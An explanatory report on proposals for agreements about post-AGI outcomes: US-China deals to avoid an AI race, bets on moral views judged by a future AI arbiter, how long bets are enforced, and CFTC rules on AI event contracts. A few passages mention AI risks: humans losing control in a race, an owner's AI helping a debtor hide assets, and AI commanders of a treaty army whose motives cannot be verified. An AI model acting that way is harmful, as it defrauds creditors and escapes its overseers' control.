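In Moorhouse's formula, a race decides only who gets the 10,000 units. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence could also start a war or end with nobody in control of the AI. It adds that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest.

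This could make a deal attractive even to a country that is almost sure to win. Suppose a race has a one-in-five chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both countries with 1 unit, and a deal would remove that danger. If the United States has a 99% chance of winning when there is no disaster, it would accept about 1,470 units instead of 9,120. The surplus rises from 879 to about 8,500. But the deal has to stop the race or make it safer, because the countries might keep racing if they only agreed to share the winnings.

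The stakes may also be lower than Moorhouse assumes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites work that challenges the idea that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the winner ended up with 7,000 units and the loser with 3,000, each country would value an even chance of winning at about 4,600 units. The surplus from an agreement would be only about 800, and negotiators might reasonably decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

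Countries could share some of the benefits without dividing them. A commentary from LawAI, a research group on law and AI, points out that anyone can copy a frontier model at no cost, so the leader could let its rival catch up instantly by sharing the model. LawAI calls a simple promise to share it naive, and the leader would have the same motive to break it as to keep all the resources. The countries would still have to divide land, energy and chips, which can't be copied in the same way.

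### If enforcement improves

An agreement is useful only if the winner honors it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals. Moorhouse agrees that enforcement is uncertain, but hopes that advanced AI will make it easier to monitor the parties and enforce the agreement. That possibility gives the countries a reason to wait, which his formula leaves out.

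Suppose the odds are even, and a deal signed today to split everything equally has a 50% chance of holding. If it fails, the countries return to the original gamble. Each would value this deal at about 700 units. Next year one country will have a 90% chance of winning and will insist on a split of 7,000 to 3,000, but better monitoring will give the deal a 90% chance of holding. Each country, not knowing which side it will be on, would value that deal at about 3,100 units. They should wait unless they think the race has more than a 43% chance of ending before they can sign.

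The two countries could also agree on the shares now and add better monitoring later. But whichever country pulled ahead would then have a reason to delay the monitoring, so the deal would at least have to commit both to specific inspections by specific dates.

Countries could also promise less. Moorhouse suggests that a first deal might cover only the resources they can use within about 20 years. He compares this to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. But one country may be much stronger by the time they renegotiate, and countries might race to gain that advantage as the date approaches.

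### What readers proposed instead

Moorhouse posted a summary of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers proposed different deals. One reader, OscarD, worried that two powers spreading into space might threaten each other, go to war or waste resources in a rush to claim them. OscarD suggested that the United States and China instead build one superintelligence together and give each country some influence over its decisions. They might also let the AI reflect on moral questions, since each government presumably expects honest reflection to support its own values. At least one of them would be wrong, so part of the gain would come from disagreement, as it does in an ordinary bet. A joint system would avoid the need to enforce a division between two rivals, but a single mistake in its design would affect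 everyone.

Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to do it safely. The disaster example supports this, because most of the benefit to a country that is almost sure to win comes from avoiding the disaster. The two ideas are also compatible, since the leading country would give up more by pausing and a promised share of later gains could compensate it.

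Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted that some deals have to be made early but doubted that anyone yet knows which ones are wise. He suggested that the parties might agree only on general principles of exchange and trust better-informed people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would protect Bob from terms that later turned out to be foolish. But Bob is paying for protection in a future where Annie has 10 units left and would rather not give him 8 of them. It is easier to hold her to a promise of 8 units than to a promise to be fair, unless they have already chosen someone they both trust to decide what is fair.

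## Agreements that depend on moral or philosophical findings

Some people would have far more use for money if a particular moral view turned out to be right. A donor might suspect that totalism is right, meaning that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, so creating extra happy lives is good in itself. Money that helps fill other star systems with happy people could then do enormous good, whereas if totalism is wrong, she has only the usual good causes to support. Someone whose plans don't depend on the answer can sell her a claim that pays only if totalism is right. People could make similar deals over which theory of consciousness is correct, or whether a person survives being copied into a computer.

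### Ava and Ben

In Forethought's example, Ava and Ben agree that totalism has a 10% chance of being correct and that, if it is, each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good. Without a deal, each will own 50 units either way. Ava cares only about doing good, while Ben has no strong moral view and values a unit equally in both cases. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it is not.

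| | If totalism is right (10%) | If it is wrong (90%) | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava without the deal | 50 | 50 | 545 |
| Ava with the deal | 100 | 44 | 1,039.6 |
| Ben without the deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben with the deal | 0 | 56 | 50.4 |

Ava counts each high-stakes unit 100 times, so her average without the deal is 0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50, or 545. The deal nearly doubles it. Ben gains less than 1%, because the 6 units he receives are only slightly more than the 5.6 he needs to break even. He could have asked for far more, because his 50 high-stakes units are worth 500 to Ava and all of her low-stakes units together are worth only 45.

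The example assumes that Ben doesn't mind a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. If he valued wealth logarithmically, he would never sell all 50 of his high-stakes units, but he would sell 40 of them for about 10 low-stakes units. Ava's average would still rise to 936.

### The ceiling on moral leverage

Ben has only 50 units to sell, so Ava can at most double what she owns if totalism is right, however much she cares about it. Two equally wealthy great powers would face the same limit.

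In a larger market, Ava could sell all 50 of her low-stakes units. At fair odds, each would buy nine high-stakes units, so she would get 450, which is all the high-stakes units that nine people like Ben own. She would then have 500 units if totalism is right and none if it is wrong. Her average would be 0.1 × 100 × 500, or 5,000, about 9.2 times her starting average.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let q be the probability of high stakes, m the number of times more good a unit does in that case, and w what Ava owns in either case. Without trading, her average is w(qm + 1 − q). If she sells all her low-stakes units at fair odds, she ends up with w/q high-stakes units, which are worth q × m × w/q, or mw. Dividing the second figure by the first gives her maximum gain:

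m / (qm + 1 − q).

This is 9.2 when q is 10% and m is 100. Raising m to 1,000 increases it only to 9.9. It can never reach 1/q, which is 10 here, because the denominator is always larger than qm.

The ceiling depends on how improbable the view is because trading changes only the number of units Ava owns. A larger m makes all her units more valuable, including the 50 she already had. The number she can buy depends on the odds. A claim that pays one time in ten costs a tenth as much as a certain unit, so she can get ten such claims for one certain unit. For a view with a 1% chance of being right, she could get up to a hundred.

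The ceiling is lower if many people want the same claims. If people who share Ava's aims own a fifth of all resources, together they can't increase their high-stakes holdings more than fivefold, because they would then hold everything. They benefit from each other's deals, since any unit Ava wins goes to a cause they all support. Forethought suggests they might agree to each give up a little, although any of them could hold out for better terms.

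### Moral trade without a verdict

People with different moral views can also trade without finding out who is right. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as any trade that the parties' moral differences make possible. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but doesn't think animals matter. He agrees to stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Both think this trade makes the world better.

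Victoria and Paul must each trust that the other is keeping the bargain and that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without it. Ord thinks the second kind of trust is especially hard to secure, since Paul himself may not know whether he would have given up meat next year anyway. People might also start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay them to stop.

Americans have tried moral trade with votes. In 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of the third-party candidate Ralph Nader in closely fought states with Democrats in safe states. The Nader supporter could then vote for the Democratic candidate where the vote was more likely to affect the result, and the Democrat could vote for Nader in return. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal if no money changed hands. Another site planned to cancel out donations to opposing parties in 2012 and send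 the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades.

Ava doesn't need to know how Ben would otherwise have used his units, because they are worth the same to her whatever he would have done. But she wants more resources only if totalism is right, and ordinary moral trade can't set that condition. An agreement that did would need somebody to announce whether totalism is right.

### An AI system as arbiter

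Ava and Ben might ask a wise friend to judge. If they have no friend they both trust that much, Forethought suggests using an AI system:

1. They choose a developer they both roughly trust, whose future model will be the arbiter.
2. They agree on the wording of the question.
3. They agree on tests of fairness, openness and rigor that the model must pass.
4. They set a date.
5. On that date, the model reviews the state of the debate and reasons about the question itself. It finds for Ava or for Ben, or declares no result, which cancels the deal.

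AI systems already do reasonably well on factual disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had five models judge 259 disputed Polymarket contracts, using only information from before the final ruling. The best three agreed with the ruling 88% to 90% of the time, and the worst 71%. The rulings may have been wrong. One notorious dispute was about whether a jacket that Ukraine's president wore to a NATO summit counted as a suit. But the models had news reports and a rulebook to work from, which they wouldn't have when judging whether totalism is true.

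a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency, proposes fixing the exact model and prompt when people create a contract. Neither side could then look for a friendlier judge later. This works for an election, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. On a moral question, Ben could put the agreed prompt to the agreed model tonight and refuse to sign if he didn't like the answer. Ava and Ben therefore need a model that doesn't exist yet, which means they can't inspect it before they sign.

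#### Bias from training

The result could depend on which developer's model is used. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six developers a survey with 119 possible positions on human nature, knowledge, morality and the world. All eight agreed on 53 of the positions. One of their sharpest disagreements was over whether morality has a transcendent source, a question close to moral realism. Using a panel of models from several developers would help only partly, because the models share much of their training data and could all be wrong.

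Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared a Llama model before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The assistant described the world as less good, less safe and less alive than the raw model did. A developer could therefore shift a verdict by accident, or deliberately if it had money at stake. However, quick survey answers may be a poor guide to what a much better model would conclude after long reasoning.

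Even a fairly accurate arbiter would make the deal much less useful. Suppose the arbiter is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. It will find for totalism in 18% of cases, correctly in 9% and wrongly in 9%, so a finding in Ava's favor has only a 50% chance of being right. The break-even price of Ben's 50 units rises from 5.6 to 11, and Ava's maximum gain in a large market falls from 9.2 times to 4.6 times. If the verdict were unrelated to the truth, she would gain nothing on average.

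#### Bargaining over the prompt

Ava and Ben would each want wording that favors them, and models' moral judgments depend heavily on wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal disputes from an internet forum. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as often as the models contradicted themselves without any edits. Retelling a dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%. When the models were asked for a verdict in three different ways on a smaller sample, they gave the same answer all three times in only 35.7% of cases.

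Some of the bias in models' moral judgments can be fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on moral dilemmas and found that the answer format biased all of them. Some favored a particular word or whichever option came last, and several newer ones leaned toward approving whatever the question proposed. When the models instead wrote their decisions in prose and a second model classified them, the results largely matched the models' ratings on a numerical scale.

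Ava and Ben could each write ten versions of the question, including mirror images such as "Is totalism correct?" and "Is totalism mistaken?", and cancel the deal unless the model gives consistent answers to at least 18 of the 20. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, so a hard philosophical question might often lead to cancellation. If that happened half the time, whichever answer was true, Ava's average gain would halve. Choosing a human judge wouldn't remove the problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgments also shift with the order and wording of questions.

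#### Questions with no answer

There may be no fact about whether totalism is correct. The contract has to specify what happens in that case, and the choice affects the price. Suppose there is a 10% chance that totalism is correct, a 30% chance that some other view is, and a 60% chance that no view is. If "no fact" counts as a win for Ben, his break-even price for 50 units is still 5.6. If it cancels the deal, Ava pays him in only 30% of cases, so he needs 16.7 to break even.

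In a bet on moral realism, a finding that there are no moral facts means that whoever bet against realism wins. It is harder to tell whether an arbiter has discovered that a question has no answer or has just failed to find one. A self-resolving market would not help, because it might measure only what informed people say.

#### Rejecting the verdict

Philosophers rarely settle a moral question so firmly that everyone has to accept the answer. Someone who loses a bet on a moral question can say that the AI model that judged it was biased, and no outside record would prove them wrong. Escrow would stop them from keeping the stakes, but they might still feel cheated.

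The greater risk to Ava is a verdict she doesn't believe. If the arbiter rejects totalism and she still believes it, she has to pay Ben in the case she considers most important. Before signing, she should ask whether such a verdict would change how she spends her money. If it wouldn't, she is betting on what the model will conclude rather than on whether totalism is true.

### Whether to bet on one's own moral view

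Ava's m of 100 may also be an exaggeration. Carlsmith, a philosopher, tests a similar attitude in *Against the normative realist's wager*. Some people doubt that moral realism is true but act as if it were, because they believe that almost nothing matters otherwise. He imagines an angel offering them a deal in which she pays them $100 if there are moral facts beyond facts about the natural world, and burns them, their families and a hundred children alive if there are none. Anyone who thought that nothing mattered without such facts should accept. Carlsmith refuses, because he would care about the children even if there were no such facts.

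He suggests a milder test, a choice between saving one life if realism is true and saving several if it is false. If Ava thinks realism has a 10% chance of being true and multiplies everything by 100 if it is, she should prefer a 10% chance of saving one person to a 90% chance of saving ten. If she doesn't, her real m is lower. At an m of 2, her maximum gain is only a factor of 1.8, and at 1 she has no reason to trade.

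The comparison is harder for totalism because philosophers don't agree on how to compare the stakes under different moral theories. But Ava doesn't need an exact figure, since even with an m of 30 she could multiply her impact by 7.7. The larger danger is that she sells all her low-stakes units and then discovers an excellent use for them under a view she had never considered. If she sold only half, she could still multiply her impact by about five. Forethought accepts that people may make such deals because of moral mistakes and later regret them, which is one reason it favors voiding clauses.

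*Beyond Astronomical Waste* mentions a more radical idea, that a total utilitarian could act as if she had made such a deal even though she never did. She would once have been willing to trade influence in a universe as small as ours for influence in far richer ones, so perhaps she should give up her influence here now. But nobody in a richer universe has promised her anything, and the post acknowledges that she might reject the argument.

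### Whether resources go to people with the true view

Forethought argues that these deals tend to shift resources toward people who act on the true moral view, whatever it is. If totalism is true, Ava gets Ben's 50 units and spends them accordingly. This requires that there is a true view, that the arbiter usually finds it, and that the winners act on it after they are paid. An investor with no interest in morality, for example, could buy the same claims from Ben and spend the winnings on luxuries.

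The phrase "whatever it is" is justified only if the true view already has supporters who have enough wealth to stake and have bought claims on it. In the nine cases out of ten where totalism is wrong, Ava pays 6 units to Ben, who has no strong moral view, rather than to supporters of the true view. A view that nobody has thought of yet would gain nothing.

Ord makes a more modest claim for moral trade in general. He says that it isn't guaranteed to make the world better, but that if there is a correct moral view, people's opinions probably cluster near it, so changes they consider improvements usually will be improvements. This argument doesn't need an arbiter. It is more convincing for many small trades among people with varied views than for a deal that could give one group ten times its previous resources. Someone who thinks filling the galaxy with people would be a terrible mistake would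 be worse off by her own standards if Ava won, and she would have had no say in the deal. Ord expects the benefits to outsiders to outweigh such harms if people of all moral views take part, but people with little to stake could hardly take part.

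## Making the agreements binding

Ben promised Ava everything he owned if totalism turned out to be right, but she can't rely on his promise unless something will make him pay. A treaty to share the stars would raise the same problem, as does Colbourn's smaller debt to Grilo. Friends who bet $100 can usually trust each other. With larger sums and longer waits, guaranteeing payment costs more and the guarantees fail more often. Some of the wealth people want to share also doesn't exist yet.

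### Reputation and collateral

Colbourn wanted to rely on his reputation but did not expect strangers to take his word for it. Relying on reputation requires no setup, and it works best between people who will still be in touch when the bet falls due. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk (2019) describes making most long bets this way, with just an email to confirm the terms. However, the method is less reliable for longer bets. Grilo expected to receive 90% of what Colbourn owed him after 3.67 years. If the yearly risk of default stayed the same, he could expect only 75% after ten years and 56% after twenty.

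A house is attractive as collateral because its owner can keep living in it. Ingrid, who would have had to lock up €20,000 to secure her bet on extinction, could pledge her house instead and spend the optimist's €10,000. One potential counterparty was willing to bet up to $10,000 if Colbourn could offer this kind of security. But Colbourn had heard from somebody who had consulted a lawyer that a court would not enforce the contract. Over ten years or more, the house might also lose value, or a bank with an earlier mortgage might take most of the proceeds of a sale.

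An automatic contract on a blockchain avoids the courts, because software holds the collateral and releases it under fixed rules. But to guarantee $20,000 even after a 75% fall in the price of his cryptocurrency, Colbourn would have to lock up $80,000. He would keep any gain in price, but he couldn't spend the money in the meantime. Somebody also has to enter the result into the software. If the contract runs for twenty years, its code has to withstand attackers looking for mistakes throughout that time.

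### Escrow and payment through charities

Escrow protects the winner better, if the escrow agent is still in business when the bet ends. Long Bets, a website run by the Long Now Foundation, offers a version where both sides donate their stakes at the start and the winner's chosen charity receives the money. Kevin Kelly, who is involved with the site, explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that paying charities avoids laws against wagering. The foundation reviews the terms, settles disputes and keeps half the investment growth. According to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, it also charges $50 for each prediction.

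jefftk calculated what this costs if investments grow by 6% a year, including inflation. The table extends the calculation to other periods and methods.

| How the two sides hold the stakes | Share of potential value lost after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shared investment account | none | none |
| Long Bets | 22% | 41% |
| Escrow that pays no interest | 44% | 83% |

The shared account is cheapest, but either bettor might cheat or disappear. jefftk suggests that a trusted friend could invest the stakes and give everything to the winner's charity.

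Long Bets has handled large sums. The investor Warren Buffett and the firm Protégé Partners each staked about $320,000 on whether an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds. Buffett won in 2017, and his charity received $2.2 million, as Business Insider reported. A $20,000 bet on AI has been running for much longer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which assesses whether it can be mistaken for a human in conversation. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules.

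Paying to charity suited Grilo, and Colbourn also found that it made trust easier. But it doesn't help a translator who wants to insure her own income. A site that takes both stakes at the start also can't run a prepaid bet, because the pessimist in such a bet needs the money immediately.

### Whether a court would enforce a bet

Colbourn's legal advice would be right in some jurisdictions and wrong in others. In New York, the State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014) makes every bet on an "unknown or contingent event" unlawful, and a companion section, *Contracts on account of money or property wagered, bet or staked* (2014), makes contracts on such bets void. The August 2026 bet on economic growth would almost certainly be unlawful there, and the contract void.

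New York law also makes escrow risky. Under *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-419* (2014), as published by Public.Law, a loser can sue to recover the stake from the winner or from whoever held it, even if the holder has already paid it out. Suppose Moll and Ho had put their $240,000 in escrow in New York and lost. The agent could pay the winners and then owe Moll and Ho the same $240,000, so a careful agent would refuse to hold the money.

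The plan to pledge a house would fail in Ohio, because the Ohio Revised Code's *Gaming contracts void* (2003) voids a mortgage that secures a wager as well as the wager. The Code of Virginia's *Gaming contracts void* is narrower and covers money bet on a game, horse race, sport or pastime, so it might not cover a bet on GDP. The Illinois General Assembly's *Gambling* lists elections as well as games and contests. These rules apply to private bets, and contracts on regulated exchanges also come under federal law.

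In England, Wales and Scotland, by contrast, section 335 of the *Gambling Act 2005* has prevented courts since 1 September 2007 from refusing to enforce a contract just because it relates to gambling. They can still refuse if it is unlawful for another reason. The Act also repealed an 1845 rule that had made such contracts void, but it left earlier bets unenforceable. The old rule lasted 162 years, so this kind of law is fairly dependable, but anyone who signs a 30-year bet is still relying on lawmakers not to change it.

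Since a prepaid bet works like a loan, people betting on extinction can avoid most of these problems by signing an ordinary loan agreement. The contract wouldn't need to mention AI, and a mortgage could secure it. The interest rate might still be a problem. New York caps interest on most private loans to individuals at 16% a year, which would allow Yudkowsky's terms but not Colbourn's. The gift deed that bruce drafted instead describes the payments as conditional gifts, though a judge might decide that they were actually bets.

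An ordinary loan can't replace a bet on growth, since people may be alive to pay whichever side wins. But courts may be more willing to enforce agreements that reduce a real risk than bets that arise from disagreement. They enforce insurance, even though it pays out on an uncertain event, because the buyer has something to lose. A translator who bought cover against AI taking her job could make the same argument, unlike Nora and Pavel, who only disagree about growth. She would have difficulty finding a seller, who might need an insurance license.

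### Wealth that doesn't exist yet

The largest early agreements would divide wealth that an intelligence explosion has yet to create, so nobody can put it in escrow. People might be able to stake present money instead, depending on how they come to own the new resources. Forethought considers that governments might auction these resources, hand them out, or forbid anyone to trade them.

If governments auction the resources, money the parties have now is enough, as in Beth and Bill's bet, but the wait could be long. Radio spectrum is an example. Nobody could legally own a slice of it in the early twentieth century, but companies now buy licenses at auction and resell them. The economist Ronald Coase made the case for auctions in 1959, and the first US auction took place in 1994, so a bet made when he proposed them would have taken 35 years to settle. A $10,000 stake left idle for that long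 would have missed about $45,000 of growth at 5% a year.

Winning the bet also doesn't guarantee that the money will buy much. If AI makes other buyers a thousand times richer while the escrow account only keeps up with inflation, the winner's doubled stake will still be a tiny share of total wealth.

If the government instead hands out the stars, the money people have now is too little to stake on large deals. Someone with $100,000 today might receive a claim worth $10 million, so staking everything she now owns would commit only about 1% of her later wealth. To make a bigger deal, she would have to promise part of the windfall.

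Such a promise is hard to secure under American contract law. According to the legal principles that USLegal quotes, a person can transfer the right to future income from a job she already has. If she tries to transfer income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, she has only promised to transfer it when it arrives, so the other party doesn't yet own the claim. If she then sells her stars to someone else and spends the money, the other party can sue her but might find nothing left to collect.

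The rule isn't uniform. The legal scholar Williston noted in *Assignment Of Future Rights Continued* that some American courts have upheld transfers of rights under contracts that people only expected to make. But many states don't let employees sign away future wages at all, according to Nolo's *What Is an Assignment of Contract?*. Legislatures that protect future wages would probably also want to stop people from signing away their share of the galaxy's resources.

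Forethought concludes that common-law courts today would not recognize these agreements if the parties signed them before knowing whether there would be a windfall. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because a broken promise to transfer income can still be grounds for a lawsuit. But in New York the party suing would also have to persuade the judge that the promise wasn't a wager.

### Trading influence instead

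If nobody can sell the new resources, perhaps because a public agency manages them for everyone, people can trade only their influence over how the agency uses them. Selling votes is illegal in most democracies, but swapping them may be allowed.

The court case over the Nader vote swaps began when California's secretary of state threatened to prosecute the owners of a website that had matched 5,041 people. Judge Fisher (2007), in *Porter, et al v. Jones, et al*, wrote that the threat violated the owners' right to free speech. He reasoned that vote swappers, unlike vote sellers, make no private profit and gain only a slightly better chance of the election result they want. A dissenting judge argued in *Porter v. Jones* that swapping votes is buying them, since each voter pays with a vote.

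Ben could promise to vote for Ava's preferred space policy if a future AI model finds that totalism is right, and she could promise to vote for his tax policy if it finds that totalism is wrong. Forethought knows of no precedent for a swap that depends on an uncertain outcome but guesses that the law would allow it. But the swap would be nearly impossible to enforce because ballots are secret. Nobody knows how many of the 5,041 people kept their word. Legislators vote in public and already trade support for each other's bills, so they could make such promises more credibly.

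Ava and Ben could also agree on how to spend money on political campaigns. They could put that money in escrow today, but it would buy them influence only indirectly, and others might outspend them.

### Whether property and courts would survive

A valid contract is useless if no court will enforce it when payment falls due. But many debts survived the industrial revolution. Britain redeemed the last of its undated government bonds in 2015, some of which had refinanced borrowing from the eighteenth century. The owners of AI companies will also want courts to protect their shares, and the same courts could protect smaller claims.

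However, a government might protect large fortunes and neglect the rest. Governments respect ordinary people's property partly because they need those people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could get its revenue and army from AI would have less reason to enforce a translator's claim against a billionaire. An AI system that does whatever its owner asks could also help a debtor hide assets or find gaps in a contract. The creditor might have her own system, but it would probably be weaker. If humans lost control of AI altogether, contracts between people might be unenforceable.

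A government can also cancel agreements while the courts are still working. American lenders once protected themselves against a weaker dollar by requiring repayment in gold or its equivalent. Congress canceled those clauses in 1933, and the government then cut the dollar's value in gold by 41%. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation for private contracts. A government facing mass unemployment might cancel private claims on AI fortunes in the same way, or tax away most of what they paid. That could be good policy, but people who had relied on the claims would lose money they expected.

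We can't infer much from share prices about which of these futures investors expect. If governments stopped respecting property, AI shares would be worthless, but so would most other investments.

The danger is greater for the side betting on growth. Annie promised Bob 8 units if wealth didn't grow, in return for 30 if it did. If it doesn't grow, life goes on much as it does now and a court can make her pay. But she can collect from Bob only if courts still work after an intelligence explosion. She breaks even if the chance of that is about 27% (8 divided by 30), so she can accept a good deal of doubt, and she could ask for more than 30 units to make up for it.

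The problem is worse for a worker who buys insurance against AI enriching everyone but her, because she pays now and collects only in the scenario where courts are least reliable. If she thinks courts have a 50% chance of still working then, she should pay only about half as much for the cover. AI's owners may not want to sell it at that price unless they share her doubts.

### Agreements between states

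No higher court can enforce a treaty between the United States and China. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at a similar pace, so that neither could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking the deal, and each could punish small violations before they became large. Cold War nuclear arms treaties similarly relied on satellites and inspectors to detect violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses so that both sides stayed vulnerable.

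A country that breaks an even split takes the same gamble as one that refuses it. If it values resources logarithmically, it should try only if it is more than 92% sure of success, but if it is indifferent to risk, 50% is enough. A balance between cautious powers could therefore survive some mistakes in monitoring. It would not survive if one of them secretly developed a decisive technology, and AI software is easier to hide than missile silos.

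To avoid a race before each renewal of a short agreement, the countries could extend a 20-year deal by one year every year, so that it never came close to expiring. This would help only if neither country could pull far ahead between renewals, and in an intelligence explosion one might.

Each country could also install AI systems that would damage its own assets if its government broke the deal. The other country would have to inspect those systems, but might not be able to tell whether they would act.

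More ambitiously, the two countries could build an independent army, run by AI systems designed to uphold the treaty. Whoever captured such an army would dominate everyone else, which is one reason nobody has built one with human commanders. Forethought hopes that the countries could verify the motives of AI commanders and protect them from tampering. But nobody can yet do this reliably even for today's models, and a design mistake would leave faulty commanders in charge of the world's strongest army. The leading country could also seize the army, or refuse to finish it, while it was still weaker than its makers.

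The countries might do better to merge ordinary functions first, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, currencies. Breaking away would then harm the country that left, long before anyone needed an army to prevent it. But European integration took decades, and an intelligence explosion might allow only months. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods could work, but admits that the leaders who would have to adopt them may find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

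## US rules on public contracts

People who trade on a regulated exchange avoid most of these problems, because the exchange holds both sides' money until the contract settles. But the exchange can list a contract only if the law allows it. In the United States, this depends mainly on the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law on futures and similar instruments, and on a rule that the CFTC approved on 4 December 2026.

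### The special rule

From 1974 to 2000, an exchange had to show that each new futures contract would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress repealed that requirement, and an exchange can now itself certify that a contract is legal and start trading it the next business day. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC the power to ban event contracts that are contrary to the public interest and involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The agency calls this power the special rule. It can add similar activities by regulation, but had never done so as of June 2026.

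Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the special rule, said it would prevent markets that "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". But its list omits earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, and therefore also disasters that an AI system causes by mistake.

The special rule exempts contracts on certain financial measures, but the section of the Act that is supposed to list them doesn't exist. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC treated this as a drafting error and read the exemption as covering interest rates, inflation and other macroeconomic measures. If that reading is right, the CFTC could not use the special rule to stop an exchange from listing a public version of the August 2026 bet on US growth.

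### From the 2011 rule to the 2026 rule

The CFTC's first rule under this power, issued in 2011, barred any contract that involved, related to or referred to a listed activity. The law firm Cahill notes that the rule did not define the activities or specifically require a public-interest analysis, and that nearly every attempt to apply it caused a dispute.

The CFTC formally banned contracts under the special rule only twice, both times over elections. In 2012 it stopped the exchange Nadex from listing contracts on who would win the presidency and Congress. In 2023 it stopped Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress, arguing that betting on elections was gaming and illegal in many states. A federal judge ruled in September 2024 that Kalshi's contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

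While that case was in court, the CFTC proposed a stricter rule that would have treated every contract involving a listed activity as contrary to the public interest. After the agency's leadership changed, the CFTC (2026) withdrew the proposal on 4 February 2026. In June it proposed a case-by-case test instead, and in December it approved the final version. The rule takes effect on 8 February 2027, according to *CFTC Final Rule Sets Public Interest Test for Prediction Markets* (Tupikova, 2026).

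### The two steps

According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the CFTC first asks whether a contract involves a listed activity. If it does, the agency decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest.

The definition of "involve" is now much narrower. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract involves an activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. A contract on an invasion of Taiwan would therefore involve war, but a contract on how many AI chips Taiwan exports next year would not, even if everyone trading it was thinking about an invasion.

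In the second step, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the CFTC will weigh a contract's value for hedging and the information in its price against several risks. These are manipulation, misuse of confidential information, unreliable settlement, and strain on the exchange's ability to police its market. The CFTC still expects to ban the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

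The rule also sets a timetable:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 days after listing | The CFTC must begin any review |
| Day 15 of the review | The CFTC must send the exchange its concerns in writing |
| Day 30 | The exchange may reply and offer changes |
| Day 60 | The CFTC's director of market oversight may recommend a decision |
| Day 70 | The exchange may reply to the recommendation |
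| Day 90 | The CFTC may ban the contract; otherwise trading can continue |

A contract could therefore trade for up to 100 days before the CFTC bans it, or longer if the exchange agrees to an extension. In the June proposal, the CFTC acknowledged that it could ask an exchange to suspend trading during a review but could not require it to. A contract on whether one country will bomb another within two months might pay out before the CFTC decides whether to ban it.

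### Five contracts on AI

The table applies the test to five possible contracts. The answers are an interpretation of the rule, and the CFTC might disagree.

| The contract pays if | Does it involve a listed activity? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A company announces AGI | No | Allowed |
| AI causes at least 1,000 deaths | Depends on how people die | Unclear |
| An AI-enabled attack cuts off a power grid | Yes, unlawful activity and perhaps terrorism or war | Probably banned |
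| One country strikes another's data centers | Yes, war | Almost certainly banned |
| Congress enacts a moratorium on data centers | No | Allowed |

The AGI contract never reaches the second step, so the CFTC would not consider the advantage that the company's staff have over other traders. The exchange would still have a general duty to list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. The contract might also fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because a contract on an event that directly affects one company's finances can count as a security-based swap.

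Some other AI milestones might count as gaming, which the rule defines as a recreational or entertaining activity with rules and a measurable outcome that depends on luck, skill or athletic ability. A contract on whether an AI system can beat the world chess champion would probably qualify. A contract on ARC-AGI-3 is a less clear case, since the benchmark's creators designed its games as a test.

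The contract on deaths is the hardest of the five to classify. If 1,000 patients die because a hospital's AI system miscalculates their doses, the contract might not involve any listed activity. If terrorists use AI to make a pathogen that kills as many people, the contract pays out because of terrorism. Nobody can know in advance which will happen, and the definition of "involve" doesn't settle whether one possible route to payment is enough. If the exchange excluded deaths from war, terrorism and crime, the special rule probably wouldn't apply, but people could still profit from a mass accident, which is close to what Lincoln wanted to prevent.

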